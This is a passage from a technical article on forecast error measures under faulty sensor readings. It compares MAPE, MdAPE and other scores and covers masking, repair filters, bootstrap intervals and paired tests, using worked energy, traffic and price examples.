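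| Measure | Correct | 0.5 kW | Exact zero | 5,000 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 10.1% | 554.6% | infinite | 14.5% |
| MdAPE | 10.1% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| sMAPE | 9.5% | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| WAPE | 10.1% | 15.8% | 15.9% | 84.7% |
| MASE | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50.4 |
| MAAPE (radians) | 0.100 | 0.173 | 0.174 | 0.134 |
| Mean absolute log ratio, as a percentage | 9.9% | 38.4% | infinite | 37.1% |
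| Median symmetric accuracy | 10.1% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Trimmed mean, 5% at each end | 10.1% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Winsorised mean, 5% at each end | 10.1% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Geometric mean of APEs | 7.6% | 10.9% | infinite | 8.6% |
| R-MAPE (c = 1.345) | 10.1% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Relative mean absolute error | 0.505 | 0.656 | 0.657 | 0.979 |
| MdRAE | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.535 |
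| Geometric mean relative error | 0.380 | 0.404 | 0.404 | 0.398 |
| UMBRAE | 0.448 | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.468 |

The sMAPE and the MAAPE both limit how much each hour can contribute, but the limit is so far above an ordinary error that false readings in five of every hundred hours nearly double their scores. The R-MAPE stays more accurate because it sets its limit from the spread of the APEs.

The scores for spikes make the WAPE and the MASE look nearly useless, but they are much better at ranking forecasters on the same sensor. For any actual $y$ and two forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$,

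$$\Big|\,|y-f_1|-|y-f_2|\,\Big| \le |f_1-f_2|$$

so a false reading, however absurd, can't favour one forecaster by more than the gap between the two forecasts. The true mean absolute errors of the original forecaster and the flat 40 kW forecast are 5.05 and 10 kW, a lead of 4.95 kW. Whatever the meter logs in the five hours, the lead stays between 3.95 and 5.45 kW. The WAPE and the MASE divide both forecasters' errors by the same number, so they keep the same order. The lead does become hard to see, since the WAPE with spikes is 84.7% for one and 86.6% for the other.

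Percentage errors lack this protection because the corresponding limit, the gap divided by the actual, grows without bound as the actual approaches zero. Squared errors lack it for high readings. With the five spikes, a flat forecast of 60 kW has a slightly lower root mean squared error than the original forecaster, although its true mean absolute error is about twice as large. The mean absolute error still ranks the two correctly, at 252 kW for the original and 257 kW for the flat forecast. All of this assumes that the false readings don't also feed into later forecasts. Two forecasters whose true errors are very close can still be ranked in the wrong order.

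## Removing bad readings before scoring

An evaluator who knows which readings are false can exclude or repair them before scoring, then choose an error measure that suits the purpose of the evaluation rather than one that resists outliers. A rule that excludes certain actuals from scoring is a *mask*. In the 100-hour example, masking the five misread hours gives a MAPE of 10.1% and a mean absolute error of 5.05 kW, whatever the meter logged in those hours. To *repair* a false reading, the evaluator replaces it with an estimate and scores the forecast against that estimate. With either method, it is hard to find the false readings without also removing correct ones.

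### Finding the false readings

Some data providers attach a quality flag to each reading. Qiao and colleagues used such flags to drop bad readings from seven water-quality stations off Darwin, Australia, when they built the TIME benchmark. A flag is usually better evidence of a bad reading than the value alone, because it can reflect knowledge of the instrument. But it covers only the faults that the device or its operator detected.

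Checking readings against physical limits works even when the data have no quality flags. Wind speed can't be negative, and a solar panel can't deliver power at midnight. The check also removes most placeholder codes, since −9999 is impossible for almost any quantity. It misses codes that are possible values, most commonly zero.

A check for stuck values counts how many times in a row a reading repeats. The right limit depends on how coarsely the sensor rounds. If rounding is coarse enough that half of a healthy sensor's hourly readings match the previous one by chance, ten repeats in a row occur about four times a year. With finer rounding, where only one reading in ten matches, this practically never happens.

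TIME checks a whole series instead of single runs, and flags it as nearly constant if its five most frequent values make up at least half of the readings. This finds a sensor that was dead for most of the series, but not one that was stuck for a fifth of the test. It can also flag a healthy solar plant, whose output is zero for about half of all hours. Qiao and colleagues therefore leave the final decision to people, who get advice from a language model. Their instructions to the model mention seasonal shutdowns and scheduled maintenance as patterns that can look faulty but be normal.

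### Zeros in traffic data

Traffic researchers often use a simple mask that drops every actual value equal to zero. One reason is that missing speeds are commonly stored as zero in METR-LA, a popular data set with speeds from 207 freeway detectors in Los Angeles County, recorded every five minutes from March to June 2012. PEMS-BAY, a similar data set from the San Francisco Bay Area, commonly stores them the same way. According to Cui, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Markov Network for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Data*, 8.11% of the values in METR-LA are missing, compared with 0.003% in PEMS-BAY.

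*GAS-PFN* (Natter, Vu and colleagues, 2026) masks zeros in these two data sets and four others, and describes this as standard practice. On METR-LA, its forecaster has a mean absolute error of about 4.0 miles per hour up to 30 minutes ahead. If 8.11% of the scored speeds were false zeros and the forecasts for those moments were around 60 miles per hour, counting them would make the MAPE infinite and raise the mean absolute error to about 8.5. More than half of the 8.5 would come from gaps in the data.

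The mask is fairly safe for speeds, because a detector on an empty road has no speed to record. The main exception is a complete standstill, where the mask would remove the worst congestion from the test. But the other four data sets that Natter and colleagues use contain vehicle counts, and on a quiet road at 3 am, the count in a five-minute interval may really be zero. The mask then discards a correct reading, and the score does not penalize a forecast that predicted traffic on the empty road.

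*STGAtt* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) excludes zeros because they often indicate "road closures or system errors". Only the system errors are faults, since a closed road really carries no traffic. One of the paper's two data sets counts passengers at Shanghai metro stations, where zero is correct whenever a station is closed. Leaving out those hours is reasonable if nobody needs a forecast for them, but that decision depends on the purpose of the test, not on whether the readings are faulty.

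*Sequential auditing of connected forecast errors under partial observations* (2026) decides separately for each data set whether zeros are valid. It treats zero speeds in METR-LA as missing and zero passenger counts on Montevideo's buses as valid. It also masks missing readings before averaging, and computes an hourly speed only if at least nine of the twelve five-minute readings are valid. Averaging first would hide false zeros. If three of the twelve readings are false zeros and the other nine are 60 miles per hour, a plain average gives 45, which looks like moderate congestion and would pass a later test for zeros.

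A zero mask misses other faults too. Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, note that failed detectors can report a constant value or an abnormally high one. Natter and colleagues test for exact zeros, so near-zero readings also stay in the data. With a forecast of 60 miles per hour, a false reading of 0.5 has an APE of 11,900%. Such a reading would distort Natter and colleagues' scores less, because they report absolute and squared errors, not the MAPE.

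*AirQualityBench* (2026), a benchmark for air-pollution forecasts, scores only observed values and drops actuals below 0.1 before it computes the MAPE. This removes zeros, negative codes and the smallest positive readings. But if a forecast is 10 and the actual is 0.11, the reading stays in and its APE is about 9,000%. In general, a lower limit $\tau$ on the actuals caps the APE of a forecast $f$ at

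$$100 \times \max\left(1,\ \frac{f}{\tau}-1\right)$$

so a limit of 1 instead of 0.1 would lower the cap for this forecast from 9,900% to 900%. The limit also depends on the unit. A carbon monoxide reading of 0.05 milligrams would fall below it, but the same reading written as 50 micrograms would not. And because the benchmark's absolute and squared errors keep the small readings, they describe a slightly different set of hours from its MAPE.

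Dropping zeros matters more for some measures than for others. *When, Not How Much* (2026) counted exact zeros in GIFT-Eval, a large collection of forecasting tests. On average across GIFT-Eval's data sets, windows in which at least 80% of the actuals are zero contain 3.96% of the scored values but only 0.28% of their total size, so they add little to the denominator of a measure that divides by the total, such as the WAPE. In the paper's own five data sets on rare events, 46 to 85% of the candidate windows have at least 80% zeros. Dropping zeros there would remove a large part of the test and hide every false alarm in an interval without an event.

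### A wind speed of −9999

*Time series forecasting*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library TensorFlow, uses weather records from the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry. The lowest wind speed in the file is −9999 metres per second. Wind speed can't be negative, so the tutorial treats this value as an error and replaces it with zero.

Its first examples forecast temperature and use wind only as an input, where a false calm probably does little harm. If wind speed were the target, the effect of the replacement would depend on the measure. For a forecast of 3 metres per second:

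| Stored value | Absolute error | APE |
|---|---|---|
| −9999 | 10,002 m/s | 100.03% |
| 0 | 3 m/s | infinite |
| Marked as missing | not scored | not scored |

Replacing the error code with zero mostly corrects the mean absolute error but makes the MAPE useless. Because zero is also a possible wind speed, nobody can then tell a failed instrument from a calm hour.

OpenML (2024), an online archive of data sets, has weather records from the same institute with −9999 replaced by NaN, the usual mark for a missing number. Between 0.2 and 2.8% of the values are missing, depending on the variable. An evaluator can exclude them all with one rule and still keep every real reading of calm wind.

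Replacing missing values with zeros causes problems for other weather variables too. A zero is easy to spot in air pressure data, but 0°C looks normal as a January temperature. If the filled values are also used as actuals, a forecast that was close to the true value can be scored as a large error.

### Nine interquartile ranges

When no flag or limit identifies a fault, evaluators turn to statistical filters, which compare each reading with its neighbours. TIME's filter uses the median $m_t$ of the readings in a window around time $t$ and their interquartile range $\text{IQR}_t$, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It treats a reading $y_t$ as an error if

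$$|y_t - m_t| > 9 \times \text{IQR}_t$$

and replaces it with the last valid reading. Qiao and colleagues chose the factor of 9 to preserve genuine spikes while removing technical errors. It is a lenient limit. For normally distributed readings, it lies about 12 standard deviations from the centre.

Suppose the median load in a window is 50 kW and the quartiles are 45 and 55 kW. The interquartile range is 10 kW, so the filter accepts any reading from −40 to 140 kW.

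| Record | Distance in interquartile ranges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False spike, 5,000 kW | 495 | replaced |
| Placeholder code, −9999 | 1,005 | replaced |
| Real surge, 250 kW | 20 | replaced |
| Real surge, 130 kW | 8 | kept |
| Drop-out, 0.5 kW | 4.95 | kept |

The filter keeps the drop-out, which would have an APE of about 10,000%, and deletes a real surge. When a quantity can't be negative, the filter can remove a false zero only if the interquartile range is less than a ninth of the median, which is about 5.6 kW here. Many loads vary more than that over a day. A filter on the logarithm of the load would catch drop-outs better, but it would need a separate rule for exact zeros.

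Very quiet series cause the opposite problem. If a pump is off for more than three quarters of a window, the median and the interquartile range are both zero. The published formula then places every hour in which the pump runs infinitely far from the median. A second rule flags the whole series if it contains too many such readings, so a reviewer may notice. If the pump runs too rarely to trigger that rule, the filter removes every reading taken while it was running.

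### Faulty inputs and faulty actuals

A false reading can appear in the history given to the forecaster, in the actuals used for scoring, or in both. Masking the actuals doesn't remove false readings from the history. *Sequential auditing* fills missing inputs from earlier observations but never scores a forecast against a filled value. This is sensible because the forecaster needs some input for every hour, while the evaluation can skip hours.

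Several recent benchmarks test how faults affect forecasters, rather than error measures. SensorFault-Bench, by Windmann and colleagues, adds eight kinds of artificial fault to the history, including drift, spikes, stuck values and shifted timing. It compares each forecast with the same unchanged actual, so any increase in the error is due to the faulty input. Some forecasters with a low error on clean histories got much worse when the histories contained faults. This result is useful for choosing a model, but it provides no evidence about whether a broken meter distorts the MAPE or the MdAPE more.

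*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on six data sets, also with faults only in the history. The actual values remain "the clean, unperturbed future" in all four types of fault. Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, and all catastrophic failures occurred when the fault altered the process behind the data, not just individual observations.

That second result needs some caution because the test alters the history given to the model but scores its forecast against the original future. When a real process changes in a lasting way, its future changes too. In this test, a model that correctly detects the new pattern and continues it would get a poor score. This may explain some of the failures, and perhaps why large pretrained models, which rely heavily on recent history, did worst.

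Hamad and colleagues also corrupt only inputs, by setting a random share of the detectors to zero. They define the model's breakdown point as the share at which the error exceeds 10%. This is unrelated to the breakdown point of the median.

Cleaning can also make the inputs unrealistically good. TIME repairs the whole series, so its forecasters receive a history without the worst spikes. A forecaster connected to a live sensor will receive those spikes unless the operator installs the same filter, and the filter can only use readings that have already arrived.

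### When the filter removes a real event

In the 100-hour example, the load is constant except for five real surges to 250 kW, so any filter of this kind will treat the surges as errors. The table gives the mean absolute error of two forecasters who are equally good in ordinary hours, one who misses the surges and one who forecasts them with errors of 2 to 18%.

| Treatment of the five surges | Misses the surges | Forecasts the surges |
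|---|---|---|
| Kept | 14.55 kW | 6.05 kW |
| Excluded | 5.05 kW | 5.05 kW |
| Replaced with 50 kW | 5.05 kW | 16.05 kW |

Excluding the surges hides the difference between the forecasters. Replacing them makes the better forecaster score worse than the other, because it now appears to have raised five false alarms. An evaluator who isn't sure that a reading is false should therefore exclude it rather than replace it, and should report how the score changes when it is included.

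### Repaired values and simple forecasts

Replacing a reading can distort the ranking of forecasts even when the reading was faulty. Suppose the load rises from 48 kW in one hour to 60 kW in the next, but the meter logs 5,000 kW for the second hour. The filter replaces this with the last valid reading, 48 kW. The naive forecast for that hour is also 48 kW, so it gets zero error and ranks above a forecast of 58 kW, which was much closer to the true load.

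| | Good forecaster | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| APE against the true load, 60 kW | 3.3% | 20% |
| APE against the repaired value, 48 kW | 20.8% | 0% |

The repair copies an earlier reading by the same rule as the naive forecast, so the forecast has no error at the repaired points. If 1% of the actuals are repaired, the naive forecast's MAPE falls only from 10% to 9.9%, but if 10% are repaired, it falls to 9%.

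Other repairs can put information about the future into earlier readings. Liang and colleagues had metro passenger counts for every 15 minutes and interpolated linearly between them to get a value for every five. Two thirds of the values are therefore calculated, and each depends on a later count. If 300 passengers enter in the interval recorded at 8:00 and 600 in the one recorded at 8:15, the calculated values are 400 at 8:05 and 500 at 8:10. At 8:05, a forecaster who sees 300 and 400 can extend the line to predict 500 and 600 exactly, although nobody could have known the 8:15 count yet. The published scores don't show how much this improved any model's accuracy.

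### Rules chosen after seeing the errors

An evaluator who sets the mask after looking at the scores can influence which forecaster wins, even without meaning to. Suppose the load is 50 kW in 90 hours and 2 kW in the other ten. Forecaster A has an APE of 8% in the 90 hours and 100% in the ten, while forecaster B has 10% and 20%. B has the lower mean APE over all 100 hours (11% against 17.2%), but A has the lower mean if the mask removes the ten 2 kW readings (8% against 10%).

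If all hours count, the MAPE is 17.2% for forecaster A and 11.0% for forecaster B. If a mask removes readings below 5 kW, the MAPE is 8% for A and 10% for B. Either rule sounds plausible to someone who doesn't know whether the ten low readings are real, and the developer of A has a reason to prefer the mask. The choice of rule doesn't change the MdAPE, which is 8% for A and 10% for B, but only because the median doesn't depend on how large A's errors were in those ten hours.

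A mask that depends on the forecast errors is worse. If an evaluator assumes that every APE above 100% comes from a bad reading and deletes it, a forecaster that is 5% off in 51 hours and ten times too high in the other 49 would have a MAPE of 5%. Each forecaster would also have its own worst hours removed, so different forecasters could be scored on different hours.

To guard against bias, it is best to write the rules for removing readings before computing any errors, base them only on the sensor's record, its maintenance log and other instruments, and remove the same readings for every forecaster. The evaluator should also publish how many readings each rule removed. A reader can judge the removal of 0.1% of the hours much more easily than the removal of 10%, especially if the 10% all fall in the same storm.

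### Hours without a trustworthy actual

Even a perfect mask leaves gaps, so the score covers only the remaining hours. Excluding the five misread hours in the 100-hour example would lower the MAPE from the true 10.1% to 9.6% if they had been the hardest to forecast, or raise it to 10.6% if they had been the easiest.

*Modeling Information Blackouts in Missing Not-At-Random Time Series Data* (2026) uses road-traffic data from Seattle, where roughly 5% of the readings are missing. It never treats a missing reading as an actual value. To test its method during outages, it hides valid readings and scores its estimates against them, which gives 4,236 scored values. The sensors were working at those times, so the artificial outages may be easier to estimate than real ones if real outages occur in unusual traffic.

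An evaluator can calculate how far the gaps could shift the median. The limits for a median with false readings apply here too, with $\varepsilon$ as the share of hours excluded, because each lost APE could have been above or below the median. In the example, the true MdAPE over all hours is between 9.5 and 10.7%. The range was 9.4 to 11.6% without knowing which hours failed, so identifying them narrows it by almost half. The MAPE has no comparable upper limit, since a single lost hour could have had an enormous APE.

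### Using a mask and the median together

Removing bad readings works only if the evaluator can recognize them, and the resulting score represents the whole period only if the excluded hours resemble the rest. The MdAPE doesn't require anyone to identify faults, but it works only if false APEs are a small minority, and it suits only an evaluator interested in the typical error. Because the two methods rely on different assumptions, one can protect against a failure of the other.

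Suppose the meter in the 100-hour example drops to 0.5 kW in five of the hours, and a filter finds all but the one with a forecast of 55 kW.

| | MAPE | MdAPE |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 554.6% | 10.7% |
| Four of five drop-outs excluded | 123.5% | 10.3% |
| All five excluded | 10.1% | 10.2% |

The mask removes most of the false readings, and the one that remains barely affects the median. Each false reading removed also brings the median closer to the middle of the good APEs. This helps most when many readings are false. With 40% drop-outs, the MdAPE can be far from its true value, but if a mask finds and removes three quarters of them, only about 14% of the remaining readings are false.

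Using both doesn't protect against a badly calibrated meter, whose readings look normal and pass the limits, the repeat check and the filter.

Comparing the two scores can also help the evaluator find missed drop-outs. A MAPE of 123.5% with an MdAPE of 10.3% means that a few APEs are still very large. Sorting the 96 remaining errors from largest to smallest puts the missed drop-out at the top, and the evaluator can then check it against the maintenance log. If the log confirms a fault, the evaluator can remove the reading for every forecaster. Otherwise, it should stay.

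## Deciding which measure to trust

The choice of measure depends on the quantity, the sensor and the use of the forecast. An evaluator who knows these can choose before computing any errors, which also removes the temptation to pick a measure that favours one model. Five questions narrow the options, and it saves work to ask them in this order:

1. Does zero mean "none"? If it doesn't, as with temperatures in Celsius, percentage errors are arbitrary, and neither cleaning nor a median will help.
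2. How often is the true value close to zero? The typical miss is a useful yardstick. If forecasts usually miss by 5 kW, actuals below 5 kW will usually have APEs above 100%. If one actual in twenty is that low, those hours alone add roughly five percentage points or more to the MAPE.
3. Are the odd readings false or genuine? Quality flags, maintenance logs and second instruments can answer this, but the errors can't.
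4. What share of the readings is false, and do they cluster? If 10% of a year's readings are false, the meter may have failed for two or three hours every day, or it may have been dead for five weeks.
5. What does a large error cost? If one miss of 50 kW does more harm than ten misses of 5 kW, the median is the wrong summary, however clean the data are.

| What the evaluator knows | Main measure | What to add |
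|---|---|---|
| Zero is arbitrary, or values cross zero | Mean absolute error, or MASE across several sensors | Median absolute error if some readings may be false |
| Actuals well above zero, almost no false readings | MAPE | A check for forecasts that are too low on average |
| Actuals well above zero, up to about 10% false and scattered, typical error matters | MdAPE | A high percentile and the number of suspect readings |
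| Actuals well above zero, false readings identified | After masking, whichever measure fits the cost of errors | MdAPE, in case the mask missed some |
| Actuals often truly near zero | WAPE or mean absolute error, after masking | Separate scores for low and high hours |
| Mostly true zeros with occasional demand | Root mean squared error, after masking | Counts of missed and falsely predicted demand |
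| Rare genuine extremes cause most of the cost | Errors in physical units | Miss rate and false-alarm rate for the events |
| One sensor or one period mostly false | None for that sensor or period | A separate score for the rest |
| Sensor may have drifted | None until someone checks it against a reference | The date and result of that check |

The MAPE is sound in the second row, and most readers already know it. The 10% limit in the third row is a judgement. When 10% of readings are false and scattered, they can move a true median error of 10% to between about 8.5 and 11.7%, which is tolerable for most purposes. Squared error is the recommended measure in the table for series whose values are mostly true zeros. Absolute error is lowest when the forecast is the median, which is zero in such series, so a forecaster who never predicts any demand can win.

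Daily and yearly cycles cause a milder form of the near-zero problem, because the same miss in kilowatts is a larger percentage at night than at the afternoon peak. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore consider both the MAPE and the MdAPE potentially problematic for seasonal series and prefer measures that divide by a total, such as the WAPE. Their advice makes sense if the forecast is mainly for the afternoon peak, but percentages are still reasonable if relative accuracy matters equally at all hours. Hewamalage and colleagues also recommend computing several measures as a sanity check but choosing one as the main measure, since no forecast can be optimal for all of them.

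### How precise an MdAPE is

Even with a perfect sensor, another test month would give a different score. For $n$ independent APEs, the standard error of their median is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{2f\sqrt{n}}$$

where $f$ is the density of the APEs at the median, meaning the share of hours per percentage point there. The number of APEs below the true median varies from sample to sample like the number of heads in $n$ coin tosses, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. Near the median there are about $nf$ APEs per percentage point, so the observed median has to move by $(\sqrt{n}/2)/(nf)$ points to pass that many of them, and this simplifies to the formula.

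In the 100-hour example, the APEs are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, so each percentage point contains 5% of the hours and $f$ is 0.05. If the hours were independent, the standard error of the median would be 1 / (2 × 0.05 × 10) = 1 percentage point. An evaluator can also get an interval without estimating $f$. For 100 independent hours, the 40th and 61st smallest APEs enclose the true median about 96% of the time. In the example, these are 8.0% and 12.2%.

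The median doesn't depend on the exact size of most errors, so estimating it takes more data than estimating the mean when the readings are clean. Suppose the percentage errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. The APEs then have a mean of $0.798\sigma$ and a standard deviation of $0.603\sigma$, so the relative standard error of the MAPE is $(0.603/0.798)/\sqrt{n} \approx 0.76/\sqrt{n}$. Their median is $0.674\sigma$ and their density at the median is $0.636/\sigma$, so the relative standard error of the MdAPE is about $1.17/\sqrt{n}$. For the same relative precision, the MdAPE therefore needs $(1.17/0.76)^2$, or about 2.4, times as many observations as the MAPE.

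| Distribution of the APEs | Relative SE of MAPE × √n | Relative SE of MdAPE × √n | Observations the MdAPE needs, relative to the MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread from zero | 0.58 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Absolute value of a normal variable | 0.76 | 1.17 | 2.4 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.44 | 2.1 |
| As in the second row, mean 10%, but 1% of APEs are 10,000% | 9.0 | 1.17 | 0.02 |

In the last row, one drop-out in a hundred readings reverses the comparison, and the MAPE needs about 60 times as many observations as the MdAPE. Even then, it converges on about 110% rather than the forecaster's true error.

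More data reduce the sampling error of the MdAPE but not the shift caused by false readings. With APEs spread evenly up to 20% and 5% drop-outs, the shift is about half a percentage point. In a test of 100 hours, the shift is smaller than the sampling error. Beyond about 1,500 independent hours, it is larger than the margin of a 95% interval, so the interval may exclude the true median.

### Errors that come in runs

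Hourly errors are rarely independent, because a forecaster who misjudges a cold front will be wrong for many hours in a row. If the correlation between APEs is 0.8 for neighbouring hours and decays geometrically as the hours get further apart, the standard error of the MAPE is three times what it would be if the hours were independent. A year of 8,760 hours then contains about as much information as 970 independent ones. The standard error of the MdAPE depends on how long the APEs tend to stay on the same side of the median.

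Rolling-origin tests add to the problem when their forecasts overlap. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, warn against treating the 420 test windows of their sales-forecasting prototype as 420 independent experiments. They used 14 windows for each of 30 series, and each window had a 30-day forecast. The forecasts for each series must overlap, because 14 separate ones would need 420 days and the data cover only one year.

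Block resampling takes these runs into account by keeping neighbouring hours together:

1. Compute the APE for each hour and keep the APEs in time order.
2. Choose a block length, such as one week.
3. Draw blocks at random from the series, with replacement, and join them until the new series is as long as the original.
4. Compute the MdAPE of the new series.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

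Blocks that are too short break up the runs and make the interval too narrow, while blocks that are too long leave too few to show how much the score can vary. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) sets the average block length to the cube root of the number of forecasts or the forecast horizon, whichever is larger. For a year of hourly forecasts made 24 hours ahead, the cube root is about 21, so this rule gives 24 hours. Weather patterns often last longer than a day, so a week is a safer choice. Trying several lengths is also worthwhile. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) uses blocks of four consecutive forecast targets and repeats the analysis with six and eight.

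The evaluator also has to decide what to resample, and Deka (2026), in *Reconstructing Missing Mandi Prices in North-East India with Regional Factors*, shows how much this matters. The study fills gaps in weekly prices from mandis, India's regulated wholesale markets. To score the method, Deka hid about 56,000 real price reports and compared the estimates with them. The MAPE was 19.3%, against 26.5% for SAITS, a neural network for filling gaps. The difference is 7.2 percentage points, but its interval depends on the design:

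| What each draw resamples | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| Single series, each one commodity at one market | 6.2 to 8.4 points |
| Panels, each one commodity at all markets in a state | 4.7 to 10.0 points |
| Panels and 13-week calendar blocks | 2.8 to 12.7 points |

The last interval is 4.5 times as wide as the first. Markets in the same state share price movements, so the 1,080 series are not independent. In the last design, each of the 2,000 draws uses the same calendar weeks for every panel, which keeps together any shock that hit all markets at once. The panels have different lengths, so Deka aligns the blocks by date rather than by position. The data cover just over two years, or about nine blocks of 13 weeks. Deka calls the intervals exploratory, partly because earlier results had influenced the design. Someone with ten meters in one city could likewise resample whole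 weeks for all the meters together.

Block resampling still tends to understate uncertainty when errors are strongly correlated. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* that allowing for correlation in time roughly doubled the width of an interval for economic forecasts, but they warn that such intervals remain too narrow under strong dependence, especially in small samples. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) reports the same problem for the share of actuals that fall inside prediction intervals, in simulations with very long memory and series of up to about a million steps. The MdAPE probably has this problem too, because it depends on the share of APEs below a given value.

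*Normal Limits, Nonnormal Limits, and the Bootstrap for Quantiles of Dependent Data* (2012) shows that block resampling works for medians and other quantiles if the blocks get longer as the series grows but each makes up an ever smaller share of it. The method can fail if the distribution isn't smooth at the median. For example, if a forecaster's APEs are 8% in 51 hours and 30% in 49, the resampled medians will form two separate clusters, at 8% and 30%. Kuffner, Lee and Young (2017), in *Optimal hybrid block bootstrap for sample quantiles under weak dependence*, propose choosing the number of blocks as well as their length, so that a resampled series can be shorter than the original.

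### Comparing two forecasters hour by hour

Two forecasters scored on the same hours face the same weather and the same faulty readings, so an evaluator should compare them hour by hour. The result can differ from a comparison of their medians:

| | APE of A | APE of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 2% | 6% | −4 |
| Hour 2 | 5% | 4% | +1 |
| Hour 3 | 9% | 8% | +1 |
| Mean | 5.3% | 6.0% | −0.7 |
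| Median | 5% | 6% | +1 |

A has the lower median, but B is closer in two of the three hours. The difference between the medians is −1, in favour of A, while the median of the differences is +1, in favour of B. With means, these two calculations always give the same result.

Statistical tests for paired errors therefore differ in what they compare. The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether the average difference in error is zero, dividing that average by a standard error that allows for correlation in time. According to Pohle and colleagues, it essentially assumes that the average difference is approximately normally distributed in large samples. The sign test checks whether one forecaster is closer more often than the other. With 100 independent hours, a forecaster must be closer in at least 61 for significance at the 5% level.

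The Wilcoxon signed-rank test partly accounts for the size of the differences. It ranks them from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and compares the sum of the ranks won by each forecaster. In the example, A's win by 4 points has rank 3, and B's two wins by 1 point share ranks 1 and 2, so each has rank 1.5. Both sums are 3, so the forecasters tie. Hewamalage and colleagues list the Wilcoxon rank-sum test for comparing two forecasts, but that test treats the paired errors as two unrelated samples.

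None of these tests compares two MdAPEs. To compare them, the evaluator can resample the same blocks for both forecasters, compute both MdAPEs in each draw, and take an interval for their difference. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) describes a simpler procedure for mean absolute errors. It computes a separate interval for each forecaster and reports a difference only if the intervals don't overlap. This can miss real differences, because hours that are hard for both forecasters widen both intervals but largely cancel out in a paired comparison.

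A significance test doesn't protect against false readings. In the 100-hour example with five drop-outs to 0.5 kW, the flat 40 kW forecast has a lower MAPE than the original forecaster, although its true error is about twice as large. A Diebold–Mariano test on the APEs, treating the hours as independent, gives a statistic of 2.1. This exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96, so the worse forecaster appears significantly better. The same test on errors in kilowatts gives 7.5 in favour of the original forecaster. The sign test also favours the original, which is closer in 94 hours, while the flat forecast is closer in five and one is tied.

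Values near zero can also hide real differences. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HopFormer*, compared a new forecasting model with ten neural networks on a year of electricity prices, some of them close to zero. They resampled the paired differences in blocks of 7, 14 and 28 forecast starts, with 10,000 draws each, and counted a difference only if it was significant at all three block lengths. By MASE, the new model was better than five of the ten networks. By MAPE, none of the ten differences met that standard. The near-zero prices probably contributed by making MAPE noisy, but the new model's advantage may also have been smaller by MAPE, since one competitor had a lower MAPE.

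Making more comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 independent comparisons between equally good forecasters, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. Zhang and colleagues used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

Different procedures can disagree on the same data. In the state of Tripura, Deka's method had a lower average error than its closest competitor for 13 of 16 commodities, and the Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.004. But the interval with calendar blocks was −0.9 to 11.9 percentage points, which includes zero. The test counts each commodity once and does not account for shocks that commodities share, while the interval weights every hidden price equally and allows for those shocks. An evaluator should therefore choose both the measure and the procedure in advance.

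### Reading the gap between MAPE and MdAPE

A MAPE far above the MdAPE is a good reason to inspect the data, but it can't identify the cause. The table shows three different events in the same five hours of the 100-hour example:

| What happened in the five hours | MAPE | MdAPE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meter read 5 kW while the load was 50 kW | 59.6% | 10.7% | 7.3 kW |
| The load really fell to 5 kW | 59.6% | 10.7% | 7.3 kW |
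| The load was 50 kW, but the forecasts were ten times too high | 59.6% | 10.7% | 29.8 kW |

The percentage measures are the same whether a meter failed, the load really fell, or the forecasts were absurd. The mean absolute error separates absurd forecasts from the other two cases, but telling a failed meter from a real fall in load requires outside evidence, such as an outage log. The remedy is to mask the readings if the meter failed, use a measure in kilowatts if the load fell, and correct the forecasting software if the forecasts were absurd.

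A small gap between MAPE and median APE doesn't prove that the data are clean. In Assam, Deka's method had a MAPE of 19.8% and a median APE of 14.5%, a ratio of 1.37, which is normal for skewed errors on cleaned prices. But five false spikes to 5,000 kW in the 100-hour example produce almost the same ratio, 1.36. If the meter reads 5% too low throughout, the ratio is 1.0.

The ratio therefore has no safe threshold. Comparing it with the same forecaster's ratio in earlier months is more informative. If the ratio has been near 1.3 for a year and rises to 8, something has changed, and the hours with the largest APEs are the place to start looking.

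### A specimen report

Readers can judge a score only if they know which readings it covers. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend labelling true zeros separately from missing feeds, and reporting how much an undefined percentage affects instead of replacing it with an arbitrary constant. A short report along these lines, with hypothetical figures for a meter whose load stays at 50 kW, might read:

> The table shows errors in hourly load forecasts made 24 hours ahead for one meter, from 1 January to 31 December. Before computing any errors, the evaluator set rules that exclude 175 of the 8,760 hours (2.0%), all with readings of 0.5 kW during five outages recorded in the communications log. The longest outage lasted 96 hours, in February. A technician checked the meter against a reference instrument in November and found it accurate to within 0.5%. The 95% interval for the MdAPE comes from 10,000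 resamples in blocks of one week, and blocks of two and four weeks give nearly the same result. Depending on the true errors in the excluded hours, the MdAPE for the whole year could be between 5.9 and 6.1%, before sampling error.
>
> | | Flagged hours excluded | All hours |
> |---|---|---|
> | Hours scored | 8,585 | 8,760 |
> | MdAPE | 6.0% (95% interval 5.6 to 6.4%) | 6.1% |
> | 95th percentile of the APEs | 17.4% | 19.2% |
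> | MAPE | 7.1% | 204.7% |
> | Mean absolute error | 3.5 kW | 4.5 kW |
> | 99th percentile of the absolute errors | 11.5 kW | 49.5 kW |

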